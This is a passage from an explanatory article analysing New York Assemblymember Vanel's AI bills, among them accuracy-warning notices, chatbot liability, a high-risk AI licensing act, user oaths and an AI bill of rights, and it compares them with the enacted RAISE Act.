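Vanel first introduced his bill on AI errors as A10103 on May 3, 2024, soon after the Meta episode. AI developers call such an error a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model produces in the same confident form as a true one. The bill did not pass that year, and Gonzalez and Vanel reintroduced it in January 2025 as S934 and A3411.

The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) shows how the text changed.

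| Version | Systems covered | What users must see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3411, January 2025 | Any AI system whose primary function is to generate content | A warning that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Probably $25 per user, capped at $100,000 a year |
| A3411-A, May 2025 | Self-supervised models that imitate their input data to generate synthetic content | The same warning | $1,000 per violation, with each user counted separately |
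| A3411-B, June 2025 | The same as A3411-A | A notice that outputs may be inaccurate | The same as A3411-A |

Dropping "inappropriate" made the duty much clearer, because an answer's accuracy is usually a question of fact, while people disagree about what is appropriate. The final version also removed a requirement that the warning "consistently apprise" the user, which a court might have read as requiring the warning with every answer.

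The new definition of the systems, which refers to self-supervised models, is harder to assess. Such models learn from raw data, for example by predicting the next word of a text, without people labeling the right answers first. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, treats this definition as narrower than the original, but it may be wider in one respect, because the original covered only systems whose primary function was to generate content. An accounting program with a small AI writing assistant might fall under the new definition but not the original.

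*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2025) applied the duty to the "owner, licensee or operator" of a system. That would probably have included both the company that made a model and a bank that built its customer service chatbot on it. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, noted that the bill treated business and consumer products alike, and advised companies to settle in their contracts who would show the notice and who would pay for a failure. Users could not sue. The state could impose the penalty, though the text named no agency to do it. Companies would have had 90 days to prepare after the bill became law.

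Accounts of the original penalty differ. Troutman Pepper Locke puts it at $25,000, while Digital Policy Alert's *Bill requiring warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives it as the lesser of $25 per user or $100,000 per calendar year. The second version is more likely, partly because a trade group complained in a letter that the amended bill stated no limit, which implies that the original had one. If so, a large company that failed to notify a million users would have faced a penalty of at most $100,000 a year under the original bill, and up to $1 billion under the last amended version.

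The bill was ready for an Assembly vote by June 11, 2025, but the Assembly did not pass it until January 28, 2026. By then the Senate had passed Gonzalez's version, so it recalled that bill, amended it to match Vanel's, then took up Vanel's bill, A3411-B, in its place and passed it on March 9.

### The veto and the case for notices

Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but called this bill an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach." She objected that it would have covered artistic and expressive work that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought it might violate federal free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had opposed the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association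 had also lobbied her on it.

Hochul's point about art is sound, since a warning that an image may be inaccurate doesn't help someone who asked for a picture of a dragon. But that is a reason to exempt art, and she could have sought an exemption without vetoing the bill. New York governors often sign a bill after its sponsors agree to pass changes the following year, a deal known as a chapter amendment. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) shows at least five such deals among the 61 bills that Hochul finished acting on that Monday. Vanel's was one of the 21 she vetoed. He told Campbell that he thought the language he had worked out with the industry was already flexible enough, and that he hoped for a compromise in 2027. "If we're disagreeing on the how, I can talk to the governor about that," he said.

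The constitutional objection is less convincing for chatbots that answer factual questions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Hochul on August 25 to veto the bill. CCIA (2026) argued that courts had allowed mandatory warnings only when the science was beyond dispute, as with cigarettes. But a federal district court had upheld another New York law, which makes companies disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. That case is on appeal. Few people dispute that generative AI can be wrong, and some of the companies already say so.

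CCIA also argued that notices do not work because people who see a warning too often stop noticing it, an effect known as alert fatigue. Its letter cited research on website cookie notices and on alarms that nurses hear from medical equipment. This is a reasonable worry, but the research was not about AI, and the argument was partly out of date. Most of the letter came from CCIA (2025), an earlier letter to an Assembly committee, and it still objected to the words "consistently apprise" and "inappropriate," which the Assembly had removed 14 months before. Under the final text, a company could apparently have complied by showing one fixed line on the screen. CCIA also complained that a system that only speaks has no obvious place to "display" anything, and this still applied after the amendments.

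Campbell noted that ChatGPT already has an on-screen notice, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has a warning in its terms of service but not where users type. The bill would therefore have changed little for ChatGPT's users but somewhat more for Grok's, since few people read terms of service. The benefit would still have been modest, because new users may learn from a general notice to check important answers, but not which answers are false. The notice would also have done little for Vanel and Gonzalez in 2024, because a reader could see it and still believe the allegation.

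### Liability for wrong answers

Another of Vanel's bills, A222-A, would make companies liable when a chatbot's false or misleading answers cause harm. His study commission was supposed to examine liability for AI, and this bill addresses it for chatbots.

Liability gives a company a stronger reason than a notice does to reduce errors, or to keep its chatbot away from subjects where mistakes are expensive. But liability is harder to apply. An injured person would normally have to show that the answer was false and caused the loss, and the company could reply that a sensible user would have checked. A notice would strengthen that reply, so Vanel's two approaches could work against each other unless the liability law made clear that a warning was no defense.

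A222-A is easy to confuse with S7263 and its companion A6545, which other legislators introduced to address chatbots that act as licensed professionals. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* (2026), S7263 would prohibit organizations from letting a chatbot give substantive advice that only a licensed person may give, in fields including medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work. People could sue for actual damages, and for attorneys' fees if the violation was willful. The duty would fall on the organization that offers the chatbot, not on a company that only licenses the technology to it, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

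The bills differ mainly in what makes an answer unlawful. Under S7263 it is the kind of advice, so even a correct answer to a legal question could break the rule, though anyone suing would still need to prove damages. The Bloomberg Government commentary *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. A222-A avoids that problem because liability depends on whether the answer was false or misleading and did harm, whatever the subject. If a store's chatbot misstated the refund policy and cost a customer money, the case would fall under Vanel's bill, not S7263.

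## The proposal to license high-risk AI systems

Vanel's most ambitious AI bill would require companies to get a state license before operating a high-risk advanced AI system in New York. He introduced the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act (A8195) on October 27, 2023, three weeks before Hochul vetoed his study commission. That August, Brooklyn Eagle's *Governor's panel to decide what role AI will have in New York* (2023) had called him "a proponent of artificial intelligence," and the bill's opening findings fit that description. They cite "immense benefits" from AI and warn that "excessive and burdensome regulations" could hurt national security and the economy. The bill is 21 pages long and makes it a felony to break some of its rules.

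The bill has never left committee. A8195 had no Senate companion, according to the New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary*. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists its last action as a referral to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology on January 3, 2024. Vanel reintroduced it on January 27, 2025 as A3356, with new section numbers but the same substance. The New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025) lists three other sponsors, Republican Jake Blumencranz and Democrats Alicia Hyndman and Dana Levenberg. Legilist's *A 3356* dates the latest action to January 7, 2026, when the bill was in the same committee. It will expire there when the session ends at the end of 2026.

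### What counts as high-risk

Two definitions in the New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023) set the bill's reach. An advanced AI system is any software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence," which includes learning from new data or making decisions. It becomes a high-risk advanced AI system if it can significantly harm someone's liberty, privacy, finances, or physical or mental well-being, or if it has significant implications for government, infrastructure or the environment. Ten kinds of system always count:

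- systems that cause material harm to people, wildlife or the environment
- healthcare systems, including those that diagnose patients, recommend drugs or store patient records
- systems that control cars, aircraft or other transport, if a malfunction would probably endanger people or the environment
- systems that profile people psychologically to target advertising, predict behavior or manipulate users
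- systems that run or build critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply
- financial systems, including stock trading and credit scoring
- systems that assist or replace human decisions in the police, the courts, the legislature or any government agency
- advanced surveillance systems
- autonomous weapons that can fight without meaningful human intervention
- systems that decode or interpret brain activity

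The list covers systems designed to do these things "directly or indirectly, on purpose or without purpose." A court would probably read this wording as an instruction to interpret the list broadly, though designing a system to do something seems to imply a purpose.

### The duties of a license holder

The secretary of state would issue the licenses. Most systems would need one before they went into use in New York, but the developer of an autonomous weapon would need one before starting work. Applicants would describe the system's known uses and name their officers. The secretary could reject applicants whose "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command the community's confidence.

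New York's BitLicense for cryptocurrency businesses has a very similar test. That test makes sense for a company that holds customers' money, because a dishonest owner is one of the main dangers. It is a poor test of an AI system because honest people can still build one badly. The bill does not require applicants to submit safety test results, though the secretary could write rules requiring them.

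Each license holder would set up an ethics and risk management board of at least five people, none of them an officer or director of the company. The bill says that no member "shall be required to be employed by the operator," which seems to let the company appoint its own ordinary employees, making the board less independent.

Every year the board would send the secretary a report on each system. The report would have to cover all possible uses, "whether likely or unlikely," the risks of each use regardless of probability, a plan to reduce every risk, and any failures in the past year. A member who misrepresented a risk could go to jail for up to six months. A board could probably write this report for a program that reads X-rays, but the possible uses of a general chatbot are endless, and a report that ignored probability would give far-fetched dangers the same attention as common ones.

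The secretary would also review each system's source code and results, and could issue binding recommendations. The system would create a log every time it ran, and the company would keep the logs for ten years and back up every version of the system. The company would also have to report any malfunction that hurt someone or could have done so.

The last major duty, in §425, is to have controls that can shut down all or most of the system "safely and indefinitely" within a reasonable time. The shutdown must be safe because suddenly switching off a program that balances a power grid, for example, could cause a blackout. But the section sets no specific time limit and does not require the controls to be tested, so a company could technically comply with a switch it had never tried.

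### Adding a feature to a hospital tool

The rules on changes to a system would probably affect developers most often. For example, adding lung tumor detection to a licensed program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays counts as an upgrade under the bill, because it gives the system a new function.

The developer would first build the feature in a version that no hospital was using. It would then write to the secretary to explain what the feature did, why it was needed and what new risks it might create. The secretary would have 30 business days, about six weeks, to answer, and could extend the deadline in writing by up to 30 more business days. If the secretary did not answer by the deadline, the feature would count as approved. If the secretary rejected the feature, they would have to give reasons and list the steps the developer could take to win approval.

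Reviewing a rewrite, meaning a change so large that it effectively creates a new version, would take much longer. The secretary would have 180 business days to examine it like a new application and could add up to 180 days, for a total of about 14 months. The bill does not make clear whether a lack of response from the secretary would count as approval here too.

Automatic approval is a good feature of the bill, because a slow office could not block a useful product by ignoring it. The bill's weakness is how it sorts changes. Developers could release an "update" without asking for approval, and the definition of an update covers error corrections and "any other change" intended to improve functionality, security or performance. A modification, which needs approval, is a change in how the system makes decisions.

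Many changes both correct an error and alter how a program makes decisions. A fix for a program that kept missing pneumonia in older patients would do both. A cautious developer might leave the fault in place for six weeks while waiting for permission, and a less cautious one could call almost any change an update.

### Uncontained code and prohibited systems

The bill calls code "uncontained" when so many people have copied its critical parts that nobody can realistically control its use. The category addresses a real problem, because a company that switches off its own system still cannot recall copies from other people's computers.

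An employee or officer who willfully let the code of a high-risk system out of containment without the secretary's written permission would commit a class E felony, which in New York carries up to four years in prison. Doing so negligently would be a misdemeanor. For financial systems and prohibited systems, both willful and negligent releases would be class C felonies, which carry up to 15 years. Carelessly leaking a stock-trading program would therefore be punished more heavily than carelessly leaking a program that runs a power plant, and the bill does not explain the difference. People who did not know of the risk would be exempt.

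Under the definition, whether a developer has committed this crime depends on what other people do. Code posted online would remain contained if a dozen people downloaded it, but if it became popular, the developer might have committed a felony, and could not have known this for certain on the day of the release.

Five kinds of system would be illegal to develop or operate at all under §430:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to distort behavior in harmful ways, or that exploit a group's vulnerabilities to the same end
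- systems that inflict physical or emotional harm without a valid law enforcement or self-defense purpose
- systems that predict what people will do and then act on the prediction in ways that damage their liberty, finances or mental well-being without legal justification
- systems that obtain or spread private data in violation of privacy or hacking laws
- autonomous weapons that no human can manage or override

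The first closely resembles a ban in the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in October 2023. The last overlaps with the weapons on the high-risk list. Together, the two provisions would apparently allow a licensed weapon to fire without a human decision as long as a person could step in and stop it. Knowingly operating a prohibited system would be a class D felony, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The secretary could still authorize such a system after a public hearing if the state used or closely supervised it.

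The bill also has a code of conduct with nine principles, whose initials spell REACTIONS: respect, equity, accountability, care, trust, inclusivity, oversight, notice and safety. The code would bind anyone who developed or operated a high-risk system, with or without a license, but its language is very general. AI systems "should be robust, secure, and reliable," for example, and there should "always be meaningful human oversight." A company would struggle to know when it had broken such rules, yet the secretary could base binding recommendations on them.

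### Problems with the design

No published criticism of the bill or public defense of it by Vanel has come to light. The objections here therefore come from reading the bill itself, and nobody appears to have raised them with him.

The main problem is that the definitions cover a great deal of ordinary software. Banks use programs that learn from data to spot stolen credit cards, and websites use them to choose which advertisements to show. A city agency that used an AI tool to sort complaints would be using a system that assists government decisions. Vanel's own office arguably used such a system when it had Auto-GPT draft a housing bill, since the list includes systems that assist decisions in the legislature. All of these might need a license, an ethics board and ten years of logs, which is hard to reconcile with the call for "non-intrusive safeguards" in the findings.

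The bill's treatment of open-source software is worse, because it counts the platform that hosts public code as the operator. A site such as GitHub, where programmers share code, would therefore need licenses for high-risk systems that strangers had written. It could not log each time one ran, or stop it, because the programs run on other people's machines. The site's safest course would be to remove anything that looked high-risk.

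The bill also focuses on the wrong part of a modern AI system, its source code. Large AI models get most of their behavior from their weights, the numbers they learn in training, which the bill never mentions. The source code that runs a large model can be fairly short and conventional, so an inspector could read all of it and learn little about how the model would answer a question. A company could retrain a model and completely change its behavior without altering the source code, and the approval rules might not apply. The felony for uncontained code might not cover leaked weights either, although anyone would need them to run the model. The secretary's power to review a system's results would partly make up for these gaps, and an amendment could fix the rest fairly easily.

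The drafters probably adapted parts of the bill from New York's cannabis licensing law. The bill gives tasks to a "director" it never defines, and it refers to a "registered organization," the state's term for a medical cannabis company. Such borrowing would explain why the enforcement powers, such as stop orders and seizures, are more detailed than the technical rules.

There is still a good case for licensing a smaller group of systems. Vanel has proposed liability and warning notices for chatbots, but liability mostly helps after something has gone wrong, and notices leave users to protect themselves. A regulator with access to logs and test results could find a dangerous fault before it hurt anyone. The funding is also well planned, since license fees would have to cover the full cost of the program, which would answer the budget objection Hochul made to his study commissions. But the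 state would need expert staff to review thousands of systems. The bill's advisory council, made up of the secretary, 11 state officials and four people from the AI industry, could only make recommendations.

### The law New York passed instead

New York has since regulated advanced AI through a much narrower law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it as S6953 and A6453. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025, and Hochul signed it on December 19, according to PolicyRisk's *S 6953*.

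The act applies to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and not to hospital software or credit scoring programs. The version that passed in June focused on extreme events, defining "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, as National Law Review reported. Under the final deal, developers must write safety plans and report threatening incidents within 72 hours, and the rules take effect in January 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Repeat violations can bring fines of $3 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The act has no licensing system like the one Vanel proposed, but the deal added an office in the Department of Financial Services, where developers must register and pay a fee.

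Even this law met heavy opposition. The AI Alliance, an association that supports open-source AI, told legislators that the bill would effectively block the release of open frontier models by making developers liable for uses they could not control. That objection applies more strongly to Vanel's bill, because it covers far more software and places duties on sites that host code they did not write.

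Vanel's position on the RAISE Act is unclear. The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* includes an early list of 17 co-sponsors, which names Hyndman, a co-sponsor of Vanel's licensing bill, but not Vanel. Neither his vote on the act nor any statement by him for or against it has come to light. His absence from the list is weak evidence of opposition, because members often support bills they have not sponsored.

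### User oaths and an AI bill of rights

Two weeks before the licensing bill, Vanel introduced A8105, which dealt with the people who use AI. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8105A* (2023) shows that it had a Senate companion, S8206, but did not leave its Assembly committee. He reintroduced it in January 2025 as A1342, and it went back to the Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *A 1342*.

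The bill covers surveillance tools and any AI that can produce text, images, audio or video indistinguishable from the real thing, so it would include ordinary chatbots. Before opening an account, each user would have to give a name and address and affirm under penalty of perjury that they would not use the system to break the law, cause foreseeable injury or spread falsehoods meant to mislead the public or cause panic. The company would have to send a copy of every oath to the attorney general within 30 days. The New York State Assembly's text sets the fine for knowingly failing to send one at $3,000 per oath or three times the profit from that user, whichever is greater.

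An oath might deter a few people, and it would give prosecutors a name. But it is mostly a promise about the future, so someone who meant it and later changed their mind has not lied under oath. Three of the four promises cover only uses "in violation of applicable laws," which are already illegal. To get this modest benefit, the state would collect the names and addresses of nearly everyone who used a chatbot, which would be a serious loss of privacy.

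Vanel's AI bill of rights, A3265, is meant to protect people affected by automated decisions. He proposed an earlier version in 2023. The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence bill of rights* (2025) lists eight rights and cites as its model the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House white paper from October 2022. New Yorkers would have a right to safe and effective systems, to protection from discrimination by algorithms and abusive data practices, and to control over their own data. They would also have the right to know when an automated system was in use and how it had affected a decision about them, to opt out of it, and to deal with a human instead.

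These rights are useful to someone turned down by a program for a loan or an apartment, but they would be hard to enforce. The right to opt out applies only "where appropriate," and only the attorney general could sue. The penalty would be at least three times the damages, so a company that refused to explain a decision might owe nothing if the refusal itself cost the person no money.

The bill has no Senate companion, according to the New York State Assembly's *A03265 Summary*. Vanel introduced it on the same day as A3356. Both would create an Article 5 of the State Technology Law beginning at §501, so the Legislature would have to renumber one of them to pass both.
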